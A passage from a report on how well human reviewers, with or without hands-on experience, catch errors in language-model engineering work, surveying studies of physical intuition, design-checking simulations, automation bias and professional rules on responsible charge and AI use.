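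Three invented examples show what such a reviewer might catch. In the first, a model designs a concrete beam 300 millimetres wide, with six 25-millimetre steel bars side by side near the bottom. The model correctly calculates that this is enough steel. But the concrete cover and the steel loops around the bars take up 50 millimetres on each side, leaving 200 millimetres. The bars fill 150, so the five gaps between them are only 10 millimetres wide. Concrete often contains stones up to 20 millimetres across, which won't fit through. Someone who has watched a crew pour concrete would expect hollow patches around the bars.

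In a hazard worksheet for a chemical plant, a model writes that an operator will close a valve within two minutes if a tank is about to overflow. An operator who has closed that valve knows that it is at the top of a ladder and takes 60 turns. At two seconds a turn, closing it takes the full two minutes, not counting the climb.

A model plans to stack pallets of boxes three high in a warehouse because the boxes' rated strength allows it. The rating comes from a short test on dry cardboard, but cardboard weakens when it is damp or under a steady load. The warehouse is damp, and its manager has seen bottom boxes collapse after a few weeks.

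### Experience, knowledge, access and accountability

The proposal combines bodily experience, formal knowledge of the field, access to the site, and personal accountability for the result. One person often has all four, but a firm could obtain them separately, so it matters which of them enables a reviewer to catch the error.

| | Experience of similar things | Formal knowledge | Site visit |
|---|---|---|---|
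| Crowded steel bars | Likely to help | Enough, because design codes set a minimum gap | No help before construction |
| Slow valve | Helps if the reviewer knows this valve or one like it | Little help | Enough, if someone times the job |
| Damp boxes | Likely to help | Enough, if the reviewer knows that the building is damp | Reveals the damp but not its effect on cardboard |

Hands-on experience could help in all three cases, but none strictly requires it. A program can check the gaps between bars once somebody has written down the rule, and a trainee can time the valve with a stopwatch.

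Experience and access can also depend on each other. Bubbles that form and collapse inside a pump can damage it, and may make it sound as if it is full of gravel. A visitor who has never heard a healthy pump could stand next to this one and notice nothing wrong. A vibration sensor might detect the problem, but someone has to know it's worth installing one.

Accountability gives the reviewer a reason to climb the ladder instead of assuming that two minutes is enough, but unlike hands-on experience, it doesn't teach them anything about bars, valves or cardboard. It could also make them too cautious, so they reject sound designs or ask for steel the building doesn't need.

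The case for hands-on experience itself is therefore narrower than the proposal suggests. It holds only if a reviewer who has handled such things does better than one who hasn't but is equally knowledgeable and accountable and has the same access to the site.

### Evidence that feeling a force helps

Some of the best evidence comes from teaching. *Physical Experience Enhances Science Learning* (Kontra, Lyons and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of how students learn about angular momentum, the property that makes a spinning wheel hard to tilt. College students first read about the subject. Some then held an axle with two spinning bicycle wheels and tried to tilt it upright while keeping a laser pointer's dot on a line on the wall, and others only watched (Association for Psychological Science, *Getting Hands-On Deepens Science Learning*).

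The students who had felt the wheels resist did better on a quiz. Brain scans showed more activity in areas that deal with sensation and movement as they answered, and that activity statistically explained their better scores. In a randomized experiment in a college physics class, the benefit still showed up in quizzes and homework days later.

The watchers saw the same demonstration, so feeling the force probably added something, though it may not have been information about the force. Pouw and colleagues (2016) point out that physical activity might help people learn by motivating them. The students were also beginners, and UChicago News reports that the benefit may be greatest in the early stages of learning, which professional reviewers are well past.

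A follow-up by two of the same researchers gives some reason to doubt that the benefit lasts. In *A comparison of the impact of 3 forms of "hands-on" activities*, Fischer, Agra and Beilock (2017) taught 111 people about balance and torque, the turning effect of a force. Some balanced a metre stick on their fingers, some balanced it on a pivot, and some watched an experimenter balance it on her fingers. A control group did a word search.

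Among people who scored below 45 per cent on a first test, those who handled the stick improved the most on torque questions, while those who watched did about as well as those who did a word search. Among people with higher first scores, all four groups improved by similar amounts on those questions. On harder questions, these stronger learners gained about as much from watching as from balancing the stick on their fingers. The groups were small and Fischer and colleagues report no statistical tests, so this is only a hint that people who already understand a subject gain little extra from touch.

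In *Using the force*, Cetron, Connolly and colleagues (2020) showed 24 photographs of real structures to 16 engineering students and 15 students with no engineering background. Each photograph highlighted one part of a structure. Arrows then showed proposed forces on that part, and the students judged whether the arrows were right. In the first round, the engineering students were right 74 per cent of the time and the novices 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

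The engineering students' brain activity also grouped the structures by how they carry load, as cantilevers, trusses or vertical supports, although nobody had mentioned these categories. The reviewer in the first section needed to see at once that the misread beam was a cantilever.

The study by Cetron and colleagues can't separate formal knowledge from hands-on experience, because the engineering students had taken both lectures and laboratory classes. The clearest sign of the categories was in a brain area involved in recognizing objects, while the sign in the area that controls movement was weaker and not statistically significant. Cetron and colleagues suggest that laboratory work might explain why the movement area is involved, but leave this for later research. By the fourth round, the novices' scores were no longer significantly different from the engineering students', probably because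 the novices had learned the particular pictures.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Hands-on experience would matter most if it produced tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. A model trained mostly on text would have trouble learning it.

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus say that beginners start with rules about features anyone can recognize without experience. They argue that accounts of skill that stop before the expert stage make skilled people look more rule-bound than they are. On this view, an experienced engineer may see that a column looks too thin before working out why, and a written rule would capture only part of that skill.

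This is a philosophical account of how skill develops, so it doesn't show how often an engineer's hunches are right. But even an unreliable hunch can be a useful reason to calculate. Suppose 5 of the 100 results in a report are wrong, and a reviewer has a bad feeling about 4 of those and 10 of the correct ones. Recalculating those 14 results would catch 4 of the 5 errors with about a seventh of the work of recalculating everything. If the reviewer instead rejected all 14 on instinct, 10 of the rejections would be mistakes.

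### People with bodies get physics wrong

People who take part in studies of everyday physics have spent years throwing, dropping and carrying things, yet many of them hold false beliefs about how objects move. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. More than half showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics. A ball that rolls out of a curved tube on a flat table goes straight, but many students thought an object could keep following a curve with no force acting on it.

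More experience doesn't steadily correct this error. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (1986), Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The youngest children did as well as the college students, but school-age children did worse.

Experience may even cause some of these errors. *Grounding Naïve Physics* (2014) proposes that many of them arise when people perceive something in some conditions and apply it to others where it doesn't hold. Dye's thesis on the tube problem explores the idea that people expect the ball to move as a person would, since people walk in a curve when they leave a spiral maze. The language models that ranked molecules by counting hydrogen bonds made a similar mistake by applying a good rule where it failed.

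The most relevant studies for this proposal test people on things they handle at work. In the water-level task, people see a drawing of a tilted glass and draw the surface of the water, which should be level however far the glass tilts. Two small studies using this task got opposite results. *The Price of Expertise* (Hecht and Proffitt, 1995) reported that waitresses and bartenders in Munich did worse than people in other jobs, while *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta et al., 1997) found that those in North America did better.

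In *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study at Munich's Oktoberfest with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance. They compared 200 servers and bartenders, who had worked with drinks for nine years on average, with 170 students and bus drivers without that experience.

| | Servers and bartenders | Students and bus drivers |
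|---|---|---|
| Average error in the water line | 9.2° | 9.5° |
| Within 5° of level | 59% | 51% |
| Correct path for a canister dropped from a plane | 31% | 42% |

Neither difference on the water-level task was statistically significant. The gap on the canister problem, which has nothing to do with liquids, was no longer significant once Tenney and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and education. These results therefore don't support the claim that experience makes people worse. But about four in ten people who carried liquids for a living drew the water more than five degrees off level, so years of handling something don't guarantee a correct understanding of it.

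Of the personal characteristics studied, only years of physics education reliably went with smaller errors, and the link was weak. This fits the earlier finding that many students who had taken physics still drew curved paths. People learn an equation in a course, but the equation only helps if they recognize that they need it and use it.

All these tasks used drawings, which may hide some of what people know. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out natural motion when they watched it happen than when they saw still pictures. Reviewers mostly work from still pictures. Many structural programs can animate how a frame bends under load, and an experienced reviewer may spot a wrongly fixed column base more easily in an animation than in a table of numbers, which would be simple to test.

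### Where calculation beats intuition

Anyone who has pressed down on a plastic ruler knows that long, thin things buckle. But experience with rulers gives little idea of how much a steel rod can carry. For a straight rod free to rotate at both ends, the buckling load is:

P = π²EI/L²

A slender steel rod pinned at both ends buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the rod's cross-section and L is its length. A rod 20 millimetres thick and 1 metre long buckles at about 16 kilonewtons. At 2 metres it buckles at about 4 kilonewtons, although the steel could take more than 80 kilonewtons before yielding. No one can feel the difference between 4 and 16 kilonewtons by hand, since even the smaller load is the weight of about 400 kilograms.

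Fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, is even harder to judge by feel. A crane beam can feel as solid after ten years as when it was new and still be close to cracking. For many welded steel parts, the number of load cycles before failure is proportional to 1/S³, where S is the change in stress during each cycle. Raising S by 26 per cent halves the part's life, because 1.26³ is about 2.

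With vibration, a sensible instinct can make things worse. Suppose a machine shakes a floor with a force F at a frequency f. If k is the floor's stiffness and f₀ the frequency at which it naturally vibrates, the floor moves by about:

movement = (F/k) / |1 − (f/f₀)²|

Stiffening the floor to steady it, as most people would, can make it move more. If the machine runs at 1.5 times the floor's natural frequency f₀, the movement is 0.8F/k. Doubling the stiffness k raises f₀ close to the machine's frequency, so (f/f₀)² drops from 2.25 to 1.125 and the movement rises to 4F/k, five times what it was. The formula ignores damping, which would make the increase somewhat smaller.

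Experience can still help with all three problems, because someone has to realize the calculation is needed. A report on the floor's strength can look complete without mentioning vibration. A reviewer who has stood next to such a machine is more likely to ask about it, and the formula can then show whether stiffening the floor is a good idea.

### Experience needs feedback

An expert's advantage may come more from repeatedly finding out whether a judgement was right than from handling things. Servers learn immediately when they spill a drink, but they don't find out at work that they have the wrong idea about the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass.

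If hands-on experience is valuable because of the feedback it provides, it should be more useful in jobs where feedback is frequent and clear. A warehouse manager sees crushed boxes within weeks. A plant operator learns on every shift how long a valve takes to close but may never see a tank explode. A structural engineer gets little feedback from a building, since twenty years without a collapse may mean only that no heavy snow has fallen.

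A firm choosing reviewers should therefore ask which failures they have seen and whether they learned the causes, as well as how many years they have worked. Reviewers can learn about some of the failures they haven't seen by reading reports, though a model can read those too.

### An experiment that would test the proposal

None of the experiments above involved people reviewing engineering work written by a model. A direct test would start with about ten designs that a current model produced for real buildings. A panel would use calculations and site inspections to confirm any errors in each design. Some of the designs should be sound, so that the test also measures false alarms.

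The reviewers would be structural engineers with the same qualifications and similar years of practice. Half would have spent at least two years on building sites, and the other half would have worked only in offices. The researchers would then assign three other conditions at random:

- Half of each group would visit the sites, and the rest would get only the documents.
- Half would get a checklist that experienced site engineers had written for other projects.
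- Half would have to defend their review in person.

If bodily experience matters in its own right, the engineers with site experience should find more missing physical conditions than the office engineers, even when everyone has the checklist and has visited the site. If the benefit comes from access to the site, the office engineers should catch up after a visit. If they catch up when given the checklist, the useful knowledge wasn't tacit, and software or a model could apply much of it. If the engineers with site experience find more plain arithmetic errors, that would suggest they were simply more careful or more able.

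If reviewers' detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the study would need about 30 people in each experience group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the groups. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about 65 in each. Testing whether experience matters more after a site visit would take considerably more people.

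Engineers choose whether to work on sites, and those who do may differ in other ways, which would seriously weaken the comparison. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning new graduates to six months on a site or in a design office, giving both groups the same teaching, and then having them review the same designs. If the site group found more of the missing conditions, that would be good evidence that time on a site improves reviewing. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence about engineers with twenty years of site experience, because six months is so much shorter.

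## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

An engineer who would notice a misread cantilever on its own may still miss it on page 60 of a report that has been correct so far. The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section would measure how often that happens, but it is unclear whether anyone has run one like it with engineers or safety analysts reviewing a current model's work. Older evidence suggests that checking removes many design errors but tends to miss those that produce plausible numbers. Some evidence from other fields also suggests that people are worse at finding a machine's mistakes when they see its answer first.

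### Checking other engineers' work

Engineers interviewed for STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) described 87 problems, of which only 14 were discovered in the field. In 39 cases, one engineer had found a mistake in another's work. We can't calculate the share of all errors that checks catch from these figures, because the engineers could describe only mistakes that had been discovered.

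Researchers can avoid that problem by planting the errors themselves. For *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking*, researchers added several errors to wind-load calculations for a low frame and asked practising structural engineers to check the calculations. They compared the engineers' success with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking, and concluded that earlier mathematical models of checking were too simple. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, also surveyed practising engineers, and modelled detailed checks separately from quick overview checks. A single detection rate would hide such differences, since a checker could easily notice a load that is ten times too high but miss one that is 10 per cent too low.

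A simulation gives a better idea of which errors go uncaught. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) modelled an engineer designing a concrete beam in 11 steps. The error rates came from tests of students and engineers, and were about 1.3 per cent for a one-step calculation or a table look-up and 2 per cent for reading a chart. The simulated engineer rechecked the earlier steps whenever a result looked unreasonable, such as a beam depth more than 50 per cent away from the correct one.

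| Type of step | Errors per 100 designs before rechecking | After rechecking | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 20.5 | 2.7 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 5.0 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a table | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |
| All | 28.5 | 7.6 | 73% |

The simulated engineer always knows roughly what the right depth is, which makes errors easier to catch, but the engineer still missed most of the table errors. A value from the wrong row can produce a beam that is slightly too shallow but looks fine, so the engineer has no reason to recheck it. When a solver does the arithmetic, a language model's remaining errors are mostly in the inputs, and these resemble the table errors more than the calculation errors.

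Having a second person check a design reduces errors, at least in simulations. In a simulation reported in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014), 78 per cent of designs had no errors when nobody checked them, 85 per cent when designers checked their own work, and 89 per cent when a superior checked it too. Although the superior's check added only four points, it almost eliminated designs with far too little steel and cut the chance that the simulated frame would fail from 1.1 to 0.3 in a thousand. The designer's experience made much less difference, since with a superior's check an inexperienced designer's frame failed 0.4 times in a thousand.

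That result is only weak evidence against the proposal to use experienced reviewers, because it concerns the designer's experience rather than the reviewer's, the task was simple, and de Haan and colleagues say their error probabilities are quite subjective.

*Error control in member design*, which simulated the design of a steel rafter, found that two separate checks often eliminate nearly all failures caused by human error. As with two models, the second check helps less if both checkers start from the same wrong assumption.

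### Sixteen engineers and one building

A reviewer also needs a reliable idea of the right answer. In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) gave 16 Swedish structural engineers the same five-storey concrete building and asked them to work out its loads and stability. The highest answer for the load on one column was three times the lowest, and the answers for the forces that keep the building stable varied even more.

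Small differences in assumptions can multiply to produce a gap like that. If one engineer assumes that a column supports 50 per cent more floor area than a colleague assumes, and that each square metre weighs 50 per cent more, the first engineer's load will be 2.25 times the colleague's, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

If a model's answer is 40 per cent lower than a reviewer's estimate, the reviewer can't tell from the numbers alone which is wrong. Fröderberg and Thelandersson recommend that engineers write down all their assumptions, even the apparently obvious ones. The same advice applies to a model's output, because a reviewer can check a stated floor area against the drawing but can do much less with a column load given without its assumptions.

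### The slab with half its steel

The under-reinforced slab mentioned in the first section shows how an error can get past everyone. The slab was in a large house where the walls on one floor didn't line up with those below, so it had to carry a blockwork wall with no wall underneath. According to the Institution of Structural Engineers, the designers modelled the wall as thin concrete to save time. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* explains that when the designers transferred the slab to a second program to calculate its steel, that program treated the wall as a very stiff beam, as deep as the wall was high. The model therefore included the wall as part of the slab's support, when it should have been only a load.

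An invented example shows how a hand calculation can reveal this. Suppose a strip of slab 1 metre wide spans L = 6 metres, carries w = 10 kilonewtons per metre, and supports a wall across its middle that weighs P = 20 kilonewtons. The largest bending moment is:

wL²/8 + PL/4 = 45 + 30 = 75 kNm

If the software treats the wall as a rigid support, the strip becomes two 3-metre spans and the largest moment is only 10 × 3²/8, or about 11 kNm. The error in the real slab was smaller, since it had about half the steel it needed, but a rough calculation can also reveal an error of that size.

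Nobody did one, and the Institution of Structural Engineers adds that nobody checked the idea behind the model, reviewed it independently, or had an experienced person oversee the final drawings. Nobody noticed the mistake until the blockwork wall cracked badly, shortly before the slab was due to receive a 75-millimetre layer of screed. Workers propped up the slab. The permanent repair was a heavy steel beam under the wall, which meant taking down ceilings and rerouting services.

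The commentary in Building Engineer says that anyone who glanced at the stresses shown in the wall would have thought they looked wrong for blockwork. It also says it is disturbing that nobody in the office or on site thought the steel looked odd. Some of the people who placed the bars had presumably seen many slabs, so the case is weak evidence against the idea that people with hands-on experience will notice such errors unprompted.

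In another report, Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, an engineer suggests that designers enter a masonry wall only as a load unless they're confident they can predict how it will behave in the software. This is inconvenient but usually errs on the safe side.

Outside reviewers have caught errors of this sort. In Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301*, a firm describes finding in its peer reviews that other engineers had entered column forces from transfer slabs into a spreadsheet meant only for evenly loaded slabs. Even if the spreadsheet's arithmetic was correct, the steel around the column could be wrong. Individual reports like these show which errors reviewers can catch or miss, but not how often they do so.

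### Why a draft from a machine is harder to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, when checking would have revealed an error. For the solvent tank in the section on hazard analysis, a reviewer might accept a row that lists the feed valve failing closed as a cause of overflow, or might correct every row but never ask whether a technician could be inside the tank.

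Automation bias comes from the way people divide their attention more than from carelessness, according to research by Parasuraman and Manzey, as Siddique summarises it. Suppose a hazard worksheet has 200 rows, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and each takes three minutes to check. The reviewer will come across one wrong row every two and a half hours on average. As models improve, errors become rarer and it gets harder to stay alert for them.

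Another cause is anchoring, in which a first estimate pulls later judgements towards it. An engineer who sees a column load of 1,200 kilonewtons before estimating the load may settle on assumptions that give a similar figure.

Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the model's ability. Siddique treats this as direct evidence that whether AI helps depends on how people and models work together. But the same tool improved performance on other tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that the task matters. The experiment is also three years old, and the consultants used AI to do the work rather than reviewing a finished draft.

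### How a draft could narrow a search for hazards

In *The Competence Shadow* (March 2026), Siddique argues that a model's draft can reduce the number of hazards a person finds, even if everything in the draft is correct. Suppose a person working alone finds 70 per cent of a plant's hazards and a model finds 50 per cent. If they search separately and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 per cent, so together they find 85 per cent. If the person reads the model's draft first and this cuts their own finds to 40 per cent, both miss 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent, so together they find 70 per cent, no more than the person would have found alone.

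These inputs are invented, and the misses are probably related. If their correlation were 0.3, the totals would fall to about 78 and 63 per cent.

Siddique describes four mechanisms that could cause such a drop, and gives each an illustrative value for the share of the reviewer's ability that remains. The last column of the table shows the results of applying Siddique's formula to one mechanism at a time, for a person who finds 85 per cent of hazards alone and a model that finds 65 per cent. Without any of the mechanisms, the two together would find 95 per cent.

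| Mechanism | What happens | Share remaining | Found together if only this applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft's categories limit which hazards the reviewer thinks of | 0.8 | 89% |
| Attention | Checking the draft's rows leaves less time to look for missing ones | 0.3 | 74% |
| Confidence | The reviewer drops some hazards because the model didn't list them | 0.7 | 86% |
| Time pressure | Managers see how fast the draft arrived and shorten the schedule | 0.6 | 83% |

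If all four apply, the reviewer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10 per cent, of their ability to find missing hazards. Let a be the share of hazards the model finds, h the share the person finds alone, and s the share of the person's ability that remains. The share found by one reviewer who starts from the draft is:

Q = a + (1 − a)sh = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The reviewer raises the model's score only from 65 to 68 per cent, whereas the same person working alone would score 85 per cent.

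The formula follows from its assumptions, but Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured its values in safety work. The value for attention has the largest effect, and it is based on Siddique's estimate that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking what the model wrote. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spends 30 per cent as much time searching finds 30 per cent as many hazards. People probably find the obvious hazards first, in which case the loss would be smaller.

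With these rates for the person and the model, a reviewer does better starting from the draft than working alone only if they keep more than about 67 per cent of their ability to find missing hazards. An experiment could measure how much of it they keep by giving some analysts the draft and others only the system description.

Siddique also calculates that, with a reviewer who keeps only 10 per cent, the model must find 74 per cent of hazards to match the person's 85 per cent. That appears to be an arithmetic mistake, because the formula then gives a total of only 76 per cent. Matching 85 per cent would take a model that finds about 84 per cent.

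### Four ways to combine a person and a model

The same paper compares four arrangements. One person working alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found, according to Siddique |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The model writes a draft and one person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the model search separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
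| Tool augmentation | People find the hazards, and the model formats tables and checks cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | One person finishes an analysis, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

The comparison between the top two rows is unfair because one uses three people and the other uses one. Siddique's formulas give 73 per cent for three people who all start from the draft, and 84 per cent for one person and a model that search separately. With equal numbers of people, independent searches are still about 15 points ahead.

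The smaller differences mean little. The figure for one person and a model working independently is 84 per cent, lower than the 85 per cent for the person alone, although adding a second list can't remove hazards from the first. The formula for independent analysis produces this result because it assumes that everyone misses the same 12 per cent of hazards, so no team can find more than 88 per cent. The formulas for the other arrangements have no such limit, which is why asking the model afterwards can reach 90 per cent, so we can't conclude from these figures that asking afterwards is better than independent analysis.

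All the formulas leave out the time a reviewer spends rejecting false hazards instead of searching for real ones. The formula for serial dependency also assumes that the reviewer keeps every valid hazard in the draft.

Searching before reading the draft is still sensible, because reviewers can't anchor on the draft during that first search. How much this improves the result is unknown.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

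The best evidence for searching first comes from outside engineering. Siddique cites a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that cognitive forcing functions, which make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's advice, significantly reduce over-reliance on AI. Searching first takes extra time. A firm could limit this by giving the analyst an hour or two to list hazards before opening the draft, though a short search will find less than a full one. The analyst should save that list and give a reason for dropping anything from it, because people may otherwise delete a good idea when they see that it isn't in the model's draft.

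Independent recalculation is the most promising remedy for wrong numbers. The simulations support it, and a rough hand calculation would probably have exposed the problem with the slab. The recalculation must not depend on the same possible sources of error as the original. A second engineer using the structural program with wrong data for a steel section would get the same wrong answer, so CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) recommends varied quality assurance. The checker should also take the supports and loads from the drawings rather than from the model's summary.

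Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose a manager adds 10 errors to a report, and the reviewer finds 7 of them along with 14 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 70 per cent, so the report had about 20 genuine errors and about 6 remain. This estimate is rough because a reviewer who finds 7 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Planted errors also tend to be easier to define than real ones, and someone must remove every one before the report goes out. The survey of wind-load checks used planted errors to measure detection, but good evidence is lacking on whether they also make reviewers more careful with a language model's work.

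Checklists take little effort to use, but there is similarly little evidence on how much they help reviewers of a model's work. They seem most likely to help with inputs, because a wrong support or table value often gives a result that looks normal. A reviewer can tick "Have you checked the output?" without doing anything. A better item is "Write down the bending moment from your own hand calculation", because it leaves something that another person can inspect.

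The Get It Right Initiative, which estimates that avoidable errors cost UK construction £10 to £25 billion a year, recommends that firms have people validate AI output. It doesn't specify how, and the finished document may not show what the reviewers did. Siddique points out that two failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tables can look identical even if engineers searched thoroughly for failure modes for one and only tidied up a model's draft for the other. To tell the tables apart, an outside assessor would need to see what the engineers had found before they opened the draft.

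## What do professional rules and the law require of the person who signs?

In the United States, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the documents for most buildings and public works. That engineer is responsible for any error, whether a person, a solver or a language model made it. The engineer is also expected to direct the work as it develops, so an expert who only checks the finished draft, however carefully, may not be allowed to sign it.

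### The licence and the seal

Each US state licenses engineers through its own board. NCEES, the boards' national council, writes a model law that states can adopt or change. Under the model law, an applicant must have a suitable education and engineering experience, pass the required exams and provide five references.

The seal is a stamp, now often electronic, that the engineer puts on finished documents. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a proposal to define the seal as a sign that the professional is in "responsible control of the sealed document". The more common term is "responsible charge", which means that the engineer personally directs and controls the work from start to finish.

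A seal doesn't show that the engineer has hands-on experience. The NCEES model list of qualifying experience doesn't require any time on a building site, and it counts construction work only if the applicant used engineering principles to do it. A firm that wants a reviewer with site experience has to ask about it separately.

### An AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies the concept of responsible charge to AI. The board's opinions discuss invented cases and advise engineers, but they don't have the force of law.

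In this case, an environmental engineer has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer turns to AI tools, including a drafting tool that is new to the market. The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

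The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and checked the text well, but gave the client's private information to an open tool without permission and left out technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans was.
3. The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. Engineers should still consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

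The board's third conclusion doesn't fit well with its discussion, where it says that AI shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit. An engineer who wants a clear answer on disclosure should settle it in the contract.

### Can someone who only reviews take responsible charge?

Under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, the engineer must be actively involved from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without taking part in the design, does not meet this definition.

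The case doesn't test a review-only job as well as this definition suggests, because the engineer supplied the information for both the report and the plans. The main difference between the two was how thoroughly the engineer checked them. The case shows that the board rejects a cursory review, but not how it would judge an engineer who first saw an AI design when it was finished and then checked every line.

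Some people can still work only as reviewers, looking for errors and reporting them to the engineer who seals the work, as design checkers already do. But under this definition, a firm couldn't let an agent turn a project folder into a finished design and then pay an engineer to check and seal it. The engineer would have to set the constraints first, follow the main decisions and be free to reject them. The board compares this to directing an intern, whose recommendations an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting.

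This rule makes practical sense because, once a solver does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors are in the inputs, and an engineer can prevent many of those at the start. Telling the model that the 4-metre beam is a cantilever prevents an error that a line-by-line check of the finished calculation would miss. However, an engineer who gave the model the wrong support will find it hard to notice the mistake later, so responsible charge doesn't replace an independent check.

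A model can't make an engineer competent in a new field either. In an earlier case, the board considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM that promised to make designing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse. It concluded that it would be unethical for the engineer to rely on the CD-ROM to offer design services without experience in the field.

### British guidance on checking

The UK has no general equivalent of the American seal, and engineers there mostly qualify through professional institutions. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior engineer who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. It recommends asking the model for one small step at a time, such as the formula for a beam's bending resistance, and checking that formula against the design code. Whoever used the model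 is responsible for the quality of the work.

The Institution also says that engineers can't currently rely on language models as independent checkers. Designers may use one to look for omissions in their own reasoning, but once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility.

Stricter advice applies to the higher checking categories in the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, the UK standard for major roads. Broadly, category 2 needs a checking team separate from the design team, and category 3 needs a separate organisation. In both, the designer should record which language model they used, and the checker should not use that model, or any tool built on it, to support their own analysis. Many companies' tools are another firm's model under a new name, so two tools that look unrelated can miss the same problems.

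The Institution's advice is sensible but may not go far enough. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from three companies made many of the same mistakes when judging text, so a checker who follows the advice by switching to another company's model may still miss the designer's error.

The Institution's view of models' arithmetic is out of date for the strongest models. It says that models can't calculate reliably and that a human should work through the calculations. It bases this on GPT-4's answer about its own abilities in June 2025, which was weak evidence even then. In Yang and Wang's tests, the strongest models solved every valid mechanics problem without tools, but others missed many or all of them. An engineer who doesn't know how well a particular model calculates should still use a solver. The advice about checking also still holds, because a model can do all the arithmetic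 correctly and still analyse the wrong beam.

### What other regulators ask for

North Carolina has some of the most specific rules. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) requires engineers who use AI to keep direct control of the work and oversee all the data that goes into the tool. They should review the work in progress as well as the final product, give the tool only data they have verified, and keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks.

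Engineers must also be able to reproduce the output without AI. This is easy for the cantilever, whose bending moment takes one line to calculate, but much harder for the hall in the project benchmark, where an agent had to route cables, pipes and sprinklers around 128 equipment cabinets. Neither an engineer nor the agent on a second attempt would be likely to arrive at exactly the same routes. The requirement could reasonably mean that the engineer must be able to produce and defend a sound design by other means, but the board doesn't say so explicitly.

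Most other regulators are less specific. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (January 2026) relays a position statement that NCEES adopted in 2025. Under the statement, licensed professionals must check AI output independently and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The statement doesn't define an independent check, so it's unclear whether a second language model would be enough. Idaho hasn't made the statement law, but NCEES urges state boards to write their own rules.

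The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has told its licensees that AI is a tool and that the board's rules don't directly ban it. In Canada, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) says that Alberta's engineers' professional duties still apply, and PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports responsible and transparent use in Newfoundland and Labrador. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that engineers keep responsibility for the final decision, and that AI-assisted work must meet the same safety standards as any other work. RICS, the international body for chartered surveyors, has gone further with a standard that became mandatory for its members on 9 March 2026.

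More work may also come to require a licensed engineer. An NCEES task force, citing recent structural failures, proposed adding the assessment of existing structures' condition to the model definition of engineering practice. In a state that adopted this wording, a property manager who asked a language model whether a corroded balcony was safe couldn't act on the answer in place of an engineer's assessment.

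### Insurance

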